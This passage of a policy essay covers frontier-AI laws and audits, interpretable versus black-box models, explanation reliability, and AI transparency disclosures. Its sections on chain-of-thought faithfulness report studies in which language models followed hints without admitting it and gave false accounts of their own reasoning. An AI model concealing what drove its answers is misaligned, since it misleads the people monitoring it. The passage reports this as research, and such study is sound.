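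A better reply is the evidence dilemma: if legislators had chosen one biological-weapons test in 2025, they might have tied companies to a test that newer models made useless. But this does not explain why the law accepts a framework with no measurable threshold. A state could let developers choose the test and still require them to name it, say what result would trigger action, and describe that action.

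Audits address a different part of the objection. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) presents the Illinois law as a move away from relying solely on what developers report about themselves. An auditor with access to unredacted results can find that a company skipped a test or described its results misleadingly. But the auditor checks compliance with the law and the company's own framework, so an audit makes the company's promises more credible without strengthening weak ones. The second company in the example above could pass its audit every year.

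### The White House Accord

The federal government has preferred voluntary commitments. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary government review of new frontier models, according to Latham & Watkins. On 29 September Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI.

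Mascellino describes four layers of oversight:

1. **Controls.** The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment. This includes cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and whether models enter computer systems in unintended ways.
2. **Internal checks.** A team inside the company confirms that the controls work and that staff fix the problems they find.
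3. **External audit.** An independent auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
4. **Board oversight.** An independent committee of the board receives reports from the auditors and the teams running the controls, and makes sure that the company fixes the problems.

The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised its terms as telling the companies to police themselves. The accord mentions possible later laws or regulations, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described it as only "a start".

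It had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. A Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, reports that each company agreed to form its internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. Each also committed to having minimum internal standards for its controls by 31 January 2027, and will "aim" to have a board committee review compliance by the same date.

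The auditors' task is still unclear. The accord calls for them to assess whether controls work, while the December statement says that they will "monitor model safety", which could mean testing the models. The companies may also hire them a month before the minimum standards exist. Those standards are internal, so the objection that developers set the criteria they are judged by applies here too. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

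None of these commitments requires the companies to publish the auditors' findings, which go to the board committee. The companies agreed to announce a roadmap for their technical controls by 31 December, so outsiders should learn what they plan to do. Some information about the audits could also emerge through California's law. When a large developer deploys a new model, it has to disclose how much any auditor was involved in assessing the model for catastrophic risk.

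The accord has advantages over the Illinois audit. It begins a year earlier and covers models during training. It also covers whether safety controls work, which matters more than whether a company has filed the right documents. But only the Illinois law gives customers and the public a right to a redacted report.

In October the task force also told AI companies to report incidents, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

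### Fifty states and one federal standard

Developers also object that they may have to follow different rules in every state. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) calls the result an "emerging patchwork". Even when state laws are similar, developers have to register separately and deal with different officials in each state, and Illinois will charge large developers fees to cover the cost of running its scheme. If twenty states did the same, the registrations and fees would multiply, but the public would learn nothing new.

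So far, however, the three states' laws are nearly the same. A developer that reports every incident within 72 hours meets all three ordinary deadlines, and Latham & Watkins expects companies that already comply in California and New York to need only modest changes for Illinois until the audit begins. The firm sells compliance advice, so it has little reason to understate the work involved. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that OpenAI has endorsed the shared approach as the basis for a national standard, which it calls "reverse federalism". A large developer's support suggests that the burden is bearable, though it may also suggest that the requirements are mild.

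California may accept compliance with federal incident-reporting rules in place of its own if the federal rules are at least substantially equivalent. Illinois has a similar provision, but under the amended bill the federal rules would also have to require independent audits.

Opponents of state regulation want to go further and have federal law override it, which lawyers call pre-emption. As of 29 November 2026, Congress had not passed a statute that does this, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) explains. The administration has tried other routes:

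- In December 2025 Trump ordered the attorney general to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for some federal broadband money.
- In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard".
- In July the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a proposed statement that federal regulation overrides laws like Colorado's AI Act where they conflict.

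The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argues that neither the president nor the commission has the power to override state law. Courts have not settled the question. In May, Colorado replaced its 2024 act with a narrower law based on notices, before any court had ruled on challenges from xAI and the Justice Department. Frontier developers must therefore keep following the state laws as they take effect.

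In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the FRONTIER Act. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that it would stop states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers for risk transparency, third-party auditing and incident reporting, the main subjects of the California, New York and Illinois laws. States could still regulate the companies that use AI, protect minors, and set conditions for their own purchases.

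In November, Trahan proposed turning the bill into a "floor", so that states could keep laws that protect people more than the federal one. Democrats will control the House from January, which improves the prospects for that version. But a floor requires comparing laws that differ in several ways. For example, a federal law with annual audits and a 15-day deadline for incident reports would be stricter than New York's on audits but weaker on deadlines, and a court might have to decide whether New York could keep its 72-hour rule.

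## The case for requiring interpretable models or tested performance instead

Under the EU's AI Act, a vendor can sell a black-box credit model as long as it gives banks enough information to interpret the scores. That information may include post-hoc explanations, which do not always match what the model does. Some critics therefore want the law to require interpretable models wherever they perform as well as black-box ones. Others want regulators to judge a system by its test results, as they do with many medicines.

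### Rudin's two mandates

Rudin, a computer scientist who builds interpretable models, argues that every post-hoc explanation of a black box is wrong in some cases. An explanation that always matched the black box would be a readable copy of it, so the vendor could discard the original. If the explanation matches 90% of the time, it is wrong in one case out of ten, and the people in those cases can't tell that their explanation is wrong.

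An explanation can predict a model's output correctly and still give the wrong reason for it. Suppose a model scores defendants only on age and criminal record. Both are correlated with race, so a separate explanation method could correctly predict many of the scores from race, and wrongly report that a defendant is high-risk "because they are black".

Complexity also leads to more data-entry errors. COMPAS needs more than 130 pieces of information about each defendant. If staff mistype 1% of them, about 73% of defendants will have at least one error in their file. For a model with three inputs, the figure would be 3%.

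Rudin proposes two mandates. The stricter one would ban the use of a black box for certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable model performed equally well. The weaker one would require any organisation that introduced a black box to report how accurate interpretable models are at the same task.

Rudin expects the stricter mandate to rule out commercial scores that predict reoffending, and possibly credit scores. Vendors would also lose a source of income, because they can't easily charge for each use of a rule that anyone can copy. Rudin suggests paying the creators of interpretable models a lump sum and releasing the models to the public, but concedes that too broad a mandate could deter companies from useful work.

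The weaker mandate is a disclosure rule. A bank could compare the black box's accuracy with that of an interpretable model and decide whether the difference was worth paying for. The vendor would also have to try building an interpretable model, and might find that it didn't need the black box.

### How much accuracy is at stake

Both mandates matter most if interpretable models are usually about as accurate. Rudin's main example from criminal justice is a model with three rules. It predicts that the police will arrest a defendant again within two years if the defendant is:

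- a man aged 18 to 20
- aged 21 to 23, with two or three prior offences
- any age, with more than three prior offences.

It predicts no arrest for everyone else. A computer program found these rules by searching for the list with the lowest value of:

share of past cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

The developer chooses λ, the penalty for each added rule. If λ is 0.01, the program adds a rule only if doing so reduces the error rate by at least one percentage point. On data from Broward County, Florida, the three rules produced correct and false alarms at rates similar to those of COMPAS.

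COMPAS is a weak benchmark because experts designed it by hand instead of training it on data. Two older papers report more informative comparisons with machine-learning black boxes. *Interpretable Classification Models for Recidivism Prediction* (Zeng, Ustun and Rudin, 2015) reports that simple points systems matched the most powerful black boxes on many versions of the task, although earlier interpretable methods did not. *In Pursuit of Interpretable, Fair and Accurate Machine Learning* (2020) reports that several interpretable models matched black boxes on data from Florida and Kentucky and were more accurate than COMPAS.

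Rudin's theoretical explanation is that a limited data set usually allows many different models with nearly the same accuracy. If there are enough of them, at least one is probably simple. This is a reason to look for an interpretable model, but it doesn't guarantee finding one.

The best-known evidence in credit comes from a 2018 contest run by FICO, an American credit-scoring company. FICO asked entrants to build a black box that predicted default and then explain it. Rudin and colleagues entered an interpretable model instead and won a prize. According to Rudin, interpretable models performed as well as black boxes on the contest data.

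Pratama and Tseng (2026), in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, got a different result with a newer credit dataset. They trained several models on a public set of 32,581 loan applications and tested them on 6,517. They measured AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random defaulter as riskier than a random borrower who repaid. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Logistic regression, which combines the inputs using simple weights, is the only one of these models that a person could easily follow.

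| Model | AUC | Good applicants refused, out of 5,095 | Defaulters accepted, out of 1,422 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.866 | 570 | 473 |
| Random forest (many decision trees) | 0.940 | 44 | 370 |
| Combination of five black boxes | 0.954 | 40 | 364 |

The most complex model hardly improved on the random forest, but logistic regression did far worse than either. Using logistic regression instead of the random forest would mean wrongly refusing another 526 people. This result counts against the claim that credit scoring can be made transparent without losing accuracy.

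Part of the explanation may be that Pratama and Tseng did not test the stronger interpretable models. The FICO prize went to an additive model, which calculates a separate contribution from each input and adds them up. Each contribution can follow a curve, unlike in logistic regression, so debt might matter little up to a point and then a lot. Some versions also add contributions for pairs of inputs, which would capture the interaction between debt and a missed payment in the earlier loan example. An additive model might close much of the gap in the table, but these results do not show whether it would.

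In *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening*, Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues (2026) tested an additive model with pairs of variables on survey answers from 442,067 Americans, to identify people who had had a heart attack. The model reached an AUC of 0.843, compared with 0.844 for the best of nine alternatives. The additive model scored 88,413 people in a tenth of a second, while the best alternative took 19 minutes.

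Bin Tareaf and colleagues conclude that transparency "cost nothing measurable". That is right for their data, but logistic regression also reached 0.841, so added complexity could help little there. The result is weaker evidence about the credit dataset, where complexity seems to help a lot.

The additive model's transparency is also debatable. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, argues that additive models with pairs of variables often learn patterns too irregular for practitioners to interpret or check against what they know. Koike restricts each pair to one smooth, simple shape. On six datasets, the resulting models matched the accuracy of standard additive models and came close to that of models with unrestricted pairs. So a model that people can actually read may still be less accurate, though perhaps not by much.

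Studies that compare many tasks have similar findings. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) describes a comparison on 16 drug research tasks in which interpretable models were only slightly less accurate. It also describes a study of public-policy problems that found no direct trade-off between accuracy and explainability, but also found that interpretable models were not inherently more explainable.

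### What a mandate would have to define

The stricter mandate depends on what counts as equal performance. Bin Tareaf and colleagues decided in advance to treat a difference of up to 0.005 in AUC as negligible. The best black box in their comparison led by 0.001, so a law with that margin would ban it, while a law with no margin would allow it. Small differences in AUC can also matter more in some uses than in others, so a single margin for lending and cancer screening would make little sense.

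The weaker mandate avoids this problem, but it lets the vendor choose which interpretable model to report. Even a vendor acting in good faith would make its black box look indispensable if it reported only the logistic regression in the table above. Legislators could require vendors to try several named types of model, but the list would go out of date. A contest like FICO's might work better, since outsiders with an incentive to find a good interpretable model would do the searching. But the vendor would have to give them data, and loan records are private.

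Even so, the weaker mandate seems worth adding to the documentation the EU already requires for credit models. A regulator could ask for the comparison and question a vendor that had made little effort. The stricter mandate would be harder to defend for credit until someone has tested good additive models on more lending data.

### Images and language

Rudin's claim is weaker where individual inputs, unlike age or debt, have little meaning on their own. An image classifier receives millions of pixel brightness values, and no short rule about individual pixels identifies a bird. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) notes that deep neural networks are generally the best models where data is plentiful, while additive models remain competitive on data in tables.

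Rudin proposes building readable steps into the neural network. In one design, the network compares parts of a new photograph with parts of photographs from its training. It might classify a bird as a clay-colored sparrow because the bird's head, throat and feathers resemble those of sparrows in the training photographs. The network uses these comparisons to make the classification, so they are not an explanation added afterward. Rudin reports that such networks were about as accurate as the black boxes they were based on.

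This is more informative than a heat map showing which parts of an image affected a network's output. In Rudin's example, the heat map for classifying a picture as a husky is almost the same as the one for classifying it as a flute. But the network that does the matching also learns what counts as a resemblance, so a user can see that it matched two throats without knowing whether the match was based on colour, shape or lighting.

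Large language models are an even harder case. None of Rudin's examples generates text, and no interpretable model performs nearly as well as a modern chatbot. The stricter mandate would therefore not cover general-purpose models, since it applies only where an equally good interpretable model exists. It could still cover particular uses of them. If a lender scored loan applications with a language model, a points system might work equally well.

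### Judging a system by its results

Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they have used lithium to stabilise mood for decades although its mechanism is still uncertain. They relied on evidence that the drugs helped patients. But plausible theories have sometimes misled doctors. Surgeons long treated breast cancer by removing as much tissue as possible because they believed this would make the cancer less likely to return, and clinical trials eventually showed that they were wrong.

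One argument from medical ethics is that regulators should approve an AI system for a particular task once its developer has shown that it performs that task well. Medicine understands many diseases poorly, so a clear explanation of a diagnosis may still be wrong. If a readable model misses more tumours than a black box does, choosing it for its readability harms patients.

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) argue in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence* that existing explainability methods are unlikely to produce explanations that doctors can rely on for individual patients. They recommend thorough testing, both where the developer built the system and elsewhere, and warn against making explainability a requirement.

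A release rule based on this view would resemble drug approval. The developer would name the task and the kind of patients, test the system on data from several hospitals, and run a trial comparing patients' outcomes with those under current care. After release, the developer would keep checking the system's accuracy. The rule would work for any kind of model, and a developer could comply without revealing how the system worked.

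Tests can find faults that matter to the people affected, including differences between groups. In the heart-attack data, the additive model detected 89.0% of past heart attacks in men but only 75.4% in women, and a black-box model had almost the same gap. Finding this gap did not require an explanation of either model. Bin Tareaf and colleagues reduced it from about 13 percentage points to about 1 by editing the additive model's curves, but separate cut-offs for men and women worked about as well for both models, so correcting the gap did not require an interpretable model.

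Lending is harder to test than diagnosis because lenders don't learn whether refused applicants would have repaid. A lender could estimate this by approving a small random sample of them, which would amount to a trial. Some of those loans would fail, so a lender is unlikely to do this unless a regulator requires it.

### The asthma problem

The standard reply is that a test reveals only the failures that occur in its sample. In 2015 Rich Caruana and colleagues described a neural network that predicted which pneumonia patients would die. It was more accurate than the alternatives, but it rated patients with asthma as less likely to die than other patients. Hospitals usually sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where the extra treatment kept many of them alive, so the network learned to associate asthma with a lower risk of death.

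An ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed the problem. Suppose pneumonia kills 20% of asthma patients who don't get intensive care and 5% of those who do. If the hospital treats all of them intensively, 5% die. The network learns to predict 5%, which matches further records from the same hospital. If doctors then use the predictions to decide who needs intensive care, they may send asthma patients to an ordinary ward, where 20% will die.

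Caruana and colleagues preferred a less accurate but more transparent model because they could see the weight it gave to asthma and change it. A doctor who sees that asthma counts as protection against pneumonia in the model will object before the hospital harms anyone. With the black box, the doctor would see only a low score for one patient.

Defenders of testing can answer that the network accurately predicted what it was trained to predict, which was who would die under normal care. The mistake would be using it to decide who needs intensive care. Their rule would require the developer to provide evidence for that second use too, and a trial would show that more asthma patients were dying. This answer is correct, but the trial would find the problem by harming patients, while someone reading an interpretable model could find it before anyone was harmed.

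Interpretability doesn't reveal every problem either. Two of the original inputs in the heart-attack data were a diagnosis of heart disease and a chest scan, both of which often follow a heart attack. All ten models had an AUC of about 0.89 with these inputs and about 0.84 without them. The additive model depended on them as much as the black boxes did. Held-out test data could not reveal the problem, because it contained the same two inputs. Somebody had to ask when doctors record each piece of information, which developers can document for any kind of model.

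Explanations can sometimes reveal that a model is relying on irrelevant information. Rudin mentions a neural network for reading X-rays that had picked up on the word "portable" in the images, which indicated the type of machine and had nothing to do with the patient's lungs. Rudin thinks even a post-hoc explanation would have exposed this.

Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, defend explanations against critics who doubt their reliability. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, which reviews both sides, finds a compelling case against black boxes that act autonomously, but not against all medical AI that lacks explanations. This distinction is reasonable, since a doctor who makes the final decision can sometimes notice that an asthma patient's score looks too low. But this safeguard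 depends on doctors having the time and confidence to disagree with the system.

### When explanations disagree

Advocates of interpretable models and advocates of testing both start from the idea that a post-hoc explanation may not match what the black box does. Early evidence came from comparing explanation methods with each other. Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), and 21 said they had often seen methods disagree about the same prediction. One recalled a loan denial where bankruptcy was a reason for the denial in one explanation and a reason against it in another.

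Krishna and colleagues then applied six explanation methods to models trained on several datasets, including COMPAS scores and German credit records. For a neural network trained on the COMPAS data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the factors in roughly opposite orders for several defendants. The methods often disagreed more on models with more inputs. When the researchers showed conflicting explanations to data scientists, most either followed a rule of thumb, such as trusting a favourite method, or did not know how to choose.

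Two methods can give different explanations because they answer slightly different questions, so this evidence alone doesn't show that either is wrong. More recent work shows that a single method can also give different explanations for the same decision. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran the Shapley-based method SHAP repeatedly on the same model and applicant. In one example from the German credit data, the model refused a loan with high confidence. The first run listed the main factors as the loan amount, existing credit lines and loan length. The second listed savings, current account status and credit history.

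The difference comes from sampling. The loan example had two inputs, but a real model may have 16, and an exact calculation would then need 32,768 combinations for each input. SHAP evaluates only some of these combinations and fills in the missing inputs from a sample of other people's records, here 100, so a new sample can change the ranking.

Hwang and colleagues found this instability across several datasets and types of model, even for high-confidence predictions. One way of choosing the comparison records made the explanations more consistent but could move them further from those calculated with all the records. A regulator that required stable explanations might therefore get stable but inaccurate ones.

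Bin Tareaf and colleagues tested post-hoc explanation methods on an additive model, treating it as a black box. They could measure the methods' accuracy directly because they knew exactly how much each input mattered in the model. A version of SHAP with 500 samples ranked about 93% of input pairs correctly by importance. LIME, another common method, managed about 81%, and only about six of the ten inputs it ranked highest were actually in the top ten. Guessing would order half the pairs correctly, so both methods provide real information, but neither is accurate enough for a rejected applicant to treat its ranking as fact.

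The existence of many equally accurate models, on which Rudin relies, also means that the reasons given for a decision can depend on which model is used. *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* (2026) reports that several black boxes predicted 10,000 simulated credit scores with low error, yet SHAP gave different accounts of which inputs mattered. A lender could thus change the reasons it gave by replacing one good model with another, without becoming more or less accurate. The same is true of interpretable models, because two of them can also use different inputs, but each at least shows exactly how it produced its score.

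People can also deliberately manipulate post-hoc explanations, so a regulator cannot assume that a plausible one is honest.

Post-hoc explanations still have uses. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues that even an approximate explanation can help doctors understand a system and justify their decisions. An engineer looking for a fault can also run several explanation methods and investigate the results. It is much riskier to treat one run of one method as the legal reason for refusing a loan. Legislators who want to require post-hoc explanations should at least make developers report how much the explanations change between runs and how often they mislead when tested on models whose workings are known.

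### When a language model gives its reasons

Some developers use a language model to turn SHAP values into readable sentences. Pratama and Tseng tried this with a small model and checked one result closely. A loan applicant earned $92,000 and wanted to borrow the same amount, and the credit model estimated a 94% chance of default. The written explanation listed the applicant's age, income and plan to start a venture as reasons for the high estimate, although the SHAP values showed that all three lowered it. The explanation omitted the size of the loan, which was the most important factor.

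One case cannot show how often this happens, and larger models may make fewer such mistakes. But the text was fluent enough that a loan officer would probably have accepted it. Pratama and Tseng recommend an automatic check that each factor in the text appears in the original list and points in the same direction. This would catch errors in the text but not in the SHAP values.

The reasoning that chatbots write out raises similar doubts. Researchers test it by adding a hint to a question, such as "the answer is C". If the model changes its answer to C, they check whether the reasoning mentions the hint. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reviews experiments in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. Both models date from early 2025, so these figures don't describe current models.

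Newer results suggest that it matters which text people can see. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a hint influenced models with downloadable parameters. These models write "thinking" text before the answer they show to the user.

| Where the model mentioned the hint | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Thinking and answer | 32.4% |
| Thinking only | 55.4% |
| Answer only | 0.5% |
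| Neither | 11.8% |

A reader would have learned of the hint in about a third of cases from the answers alone, and in almost nine out of ten with the thinking text as well. An auditor therefore has good reason to ask for the thinking text if a developer hides it from users. However, the researchers counted keywords, and a model can mention a hint without admitting that it followed it.

Faithfulness scores depend heavily on how they are measured. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports that one automated judge rated 69.7% of reasoning as faithful, meaning that it acknowledged the hint, while another rated 82.6% as faithful. The two differed most on hints that invited the model to agree with the user. A law that required a score of 75% would pass or fail the same models depending on which judge the regulator chose.

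Some researchers also think the hint test is too strict. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. In one of its examples, a model reinterpreted an "electrical path" as a physical path that had to stay clear, apparently to reach the hinted answer. A careful reader could notice this shift even though the model never explained it. Conversely, a model that mentions every hint may still leave out other influences that nobody thought to test.

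Researchers can also test a model's reasoning by altering a step to see whether the answer changes, or by removing the knowledge behind a step from the model itself. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) finds that results from these two approaches are related but not interchangeable, and that attempts to check the tests are tied to particular tasks. A developer could therefore report a good score on one test without showing that its model's reasoning is reliable in general.

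Even so, many researchers treat such reasoning as evidence of how the model works. Barez and colleagues estimate that 217 of 1,000 recent papers that used written reasoning depended on it for their method or safety claims, as did 14 of 35 in medicine. They recommend that developers keep using written reasoning for communication and monitoring, but report evidence of its accuracy whenever they present it as an explanation.

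### Looking inside the model

Research on internal mechanisms could provide some of that evidence. Barez and colleagues describe research that traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, added 36 and 59. The model combined ordinary addition with something like a memorised table, in which a number near 36 plus a number near 60 gives a rough total. When the researchers asked how it had got the answer, the model's explanation was the school method of adding the digits and carrying the one.

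In another case, the model was given a trigonometry problem with the hint that the answer was 4. It wrote out a calculation that led to 4, but its internal activity showed that it had started from the hint and worked backwards, which nobody could have established from the text alone. Inspecting the mechanism can therefore show that a plausible account is false, which neither better-written explanations nor ordinary accuracy tests can do.

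Beyond impressive examples, a release rule would need a method that gives the same result whoever applies it, covers the tasks that matter, and has a pass mark that people can justify. Tracing how a model does one sum does not show how it handles a loan application, and finding that part of a mechanism looks harmless does not rule out harm from another part. A law that required developers to explain their models' internal workings before release would require something that nobody can yet do for a whole language model.

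A more realistic rule would require developers to let independent researchers examine a model's parameters and internal activity. The researchers could then investigate a particular suspicion, for example that the model hides the influence of a user's nationality. The EU's AI Office can already order access to some systems. Developers could also report which internal tests they ran and the results, as long as nobody treated the report as proof that the model was safe.

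## How much developers disclose by choice and under legal duty

If the unravelling argument described the AI market well, every developer except the one with the worst product would publish what buyers want to know. The best test of this for general-purpose models, also called foundation models, is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other American universities have compiled three times since October 2023. The index mostly records voluntary disclosure, because few legal duties applied when the researchers collected their data. Evidence on legal duties comes mainly from New York City's law on hiring software, the American review of medical devices, and the safety frameworks of frontier developers.

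### How the index works

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the latest edition, scores 13 companies on 100 questions about their flagship models. The questions include whether the company discloses the size of its training data and whether it published a risk evaluation when it released the model. A company gets one point for each question on which it has published enough information, and zero otherwise. Of the 100 questions, 34 cover what went into the model, such as data, labour and computing power, 30 cover the model itself and its release, and 36 cover what happens once people are using it.

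Seven companies answered the questions in their own reports. For the other six, the researchers searched websites, model cards and papers with help from an AI agent. Two researchers scored each answer independently and agreed 89% of the time. The researchers then sent every company its draft scores. Companies corrected or added to their answers, and the average score rose by almost 10 points.

The researchers check whether a company has published an answer, but not whether the answer is true. They give every question the same weight, so an organisation chart counts as much as a risk evaluation. On some questions, a company can earn the point by stating that it lacks the information and naming the business that has it.

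### Three years of scores

| Edition | Companies | Average score | Top score | Where the information came from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 | Researchers' searches |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 | Companies' own reports |
| December 2025 | 13 | 40.7 | 95 | Reports from seven companies, searches for six |

IBM scored 95 in 2025, the highest score so far, while xAI and Midjourney, which makes an image generator, scored 14 each. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) reports that Meta fell from 60 to 31 in a year and the French developer Mistral from 55 to 18. Among the six companies that appear in all three editions, Meta and OpenAI had the two highest scores in 2023 and the two lowest in 2025.

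The averages exaggerate the changes in both directions. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* used the same 100 questions as the first edition but let companies publish new information in the reports they submitted. They did so on 16.6 questions on average, and the new information accounted for about half the points of three developers. So the researchers' request for reports produced much of the improvement in 2024, and market pressure may have had little to do with it.

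In 2025 the researchers rewrote most of the questions. Nine stayed the same, 55 were new, and some of the rest became stricter. For example, a company used to earn a point for loosely describing a model's abilities, but now it has to list the abilities it specifically trained the model to have. The researchers also added four companies, which scored 21.5 on average. Without them the 2025 average would be about 49, so they account for a good part of the apparent fall.

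Some companies became more secretive, regardless of how transparency is scored. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, published the computing power and energy it used for training in 2024 but not in 2025. Meta released its Llama 4 model without a technical report. Google published the model card for Gemini 2.5 so late that British lawmakers asked about its earlier promises. Companies also became less willing to report to researchers. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 74% of the companies contacted submitted reports in 2024, but only 30% did in 2025.

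Companies that submitted reports in 2025 scored 54 on average, compared with 25 for those that did not. This may be because open companies are more willing to write reports, or because a company knows better than an outsider where to find its own disclosures. The difference is a reason to be cautious about interpreting small gaps between companies' scores.

The latest edition on the index's website, from December 2025, predates SB 53 and the start of EU penalties for developers of general-purpose models, so it cannot show whether either has changed what companies publish.

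### What companies keep to themselves

Companies disclose least about the data and computing power that go into a model and about what happens once people use it.

| Subject | Average share of points earned |
|---|---|
| Training data: size, languages, subjects, outside access | 15% |
| How much people use the model, and for what | 25% |
| Computing power, energy and water used in training | 26% |
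| Which products, businesses and governments use the model | 29% |
| How the company obtained its training data | 31% |
| Risks | 32% |
| Capabilities | 40% |
| Release, including change logs and terms of use | 69% |
| Acceptable use policy | 69% |

Eight of the 13 companies scored zero for describing their training data. Ten disclosed none of the key facts about environmental impact, and only IBM and Writer, a company that sells AI to businesses, said what their models had cost to build. All 13 companies published their terms of use, which can help a developer defend itself in court.

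Companies also publish more about what their models can do than about what might go wrong. Twelve of the 13 published capability tests, but only four published the results of pre-release risk evaluations at the time of release. Senders in Jin and colleagues' laboratory game also disclosed favourable information more often than unfavourable information.

Even the capability tests are hard to check. Only two companies released the code and prompts that outsiders would need to repeat the tests. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the test questions, so a buyer cannot tell whether a high score reflects ability or memorised answers. The unravelling argument depends on buyers being able to verify developers' claims, and they cannot verify many of these.

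Developers now commonly publish model cards, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, but these documents often omit basic facts. Six companies, including Google and OpenAI, scored zero for information about the model itself, such as its size and architecture.

Defenders of the voluntary approach could fairly object to treating the total score as a test of unravelling, because many of the missing facts aren't about quality. A customer choosing a chatbot can try several and may not care how much water each developer used. The objection is weaker for risk evaluations, because customers cannot easily test whether a model's safeguards hold up against determined misuse. Only three companies published evidence on how well their safeguards worked.

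The wide range of scores also suggests that companies have a lot of freedom over how much they disclose. IBM earned every point for disclosing what went into its model, while Midjourney and Mistral earned none of those points, and all three stayed in business. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI scored between 31 and 46. Wan and colleagues suggest that large developers want to avoid a very low ranking but see little to gain from a high one.

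### Companies that sell to businesses

The three top scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, sell mainly to other businesses. They and Amazon, which the researchers put in the same category, averaged 68. Companies that sell to both businesses and consumers averaged 30, and the two that sell mainly to consumers averaged 22.5. The gap was widest for data, computing power and other inputs, where the business-focused companies earned about five times as many points as the others.

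Wan and colleagues attribute this to customers' needs. A business that builds a product on someone else's model takes on some of the model's risks, so it may ask where the training data came from and how the developer tested the model. A consumer would find the answers harder to use. This explanation fits the theory, which predicts more disclosure where buyers know what to ask and are suspicious when they get no reply.

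This is modest support, because the category has only four companies and Amazon scored 39. IBM and Writer may also have earned some of their usage points through the rule about missing information, since both say they lack data from the businesses that deploy their models. The four may also be unusually open for companies of their kind. One company that refused to take part told the researchers that such transparency was inappropriate for firms that focus on business customers.

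### New York City's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144 took effect in July 2023 and was the first law to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. It applies to employers, who mostly license the software from vendors, so the audit is a condition of use rather than release. An employer may not use a covered tool unless an independent auditor has examined it within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the audit on its website and tell candidates that it uses the tool.

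The auditor compares how often the tool favours people of different sexes and racial groups. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a tool that advances 50 of 100 male applicants and 40 of 100 female applicants. Dividing the women's rate by the men's gives an "impact ratio" of 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8. American regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, a rule of thumb known as the four-fifths rule. The city requires employers to report the ratio but sets no minimum.

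A few months after the law took effect, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 students look for these documents as if they were applying for jobs, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer (*Null Compliance*).

| Employers | Number searched | Posted an audit | Posted a notice to candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| With jobs open in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Without jobs open there at the time | 124 | 4 | 1 |
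| Total | 391 | 18 | 13 |

These figures do not show that 95% of employers broke the law, because it covers only employers that use such software in certain ways. An employer is covered if it relies on the tool alone, gives the tool's output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers could use identical software and only one would need an audit, depending on what each says about its own decisions. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

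Some employers may have avoided the duty by no longer using the software. One told Wright and colleagues that it had stopped using such tools for jobs in the city, and Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) also reports employers retreating from them. Others may have emailed notices or posted audits where the students could not find them. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this uncertainty, in which outsiders cannot tell whether an employer's silence is lawful.

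The published audits were nearly all favourable, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. But auditors interviewed for a companion study said many hiring tools, and perhaps most, fall below that level. Several said clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then not posted it. One employer took down an audit with ratios below 0.8, though its reason is not publicly known.

An employer may save money by keeping a bad audit private, even though the law requires publication. The fine for one continuing violation is at most $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, and a discrimination case could cost far more. Publishing a ratio of 0.6 would give the people bringing such a case evidence against the employer.

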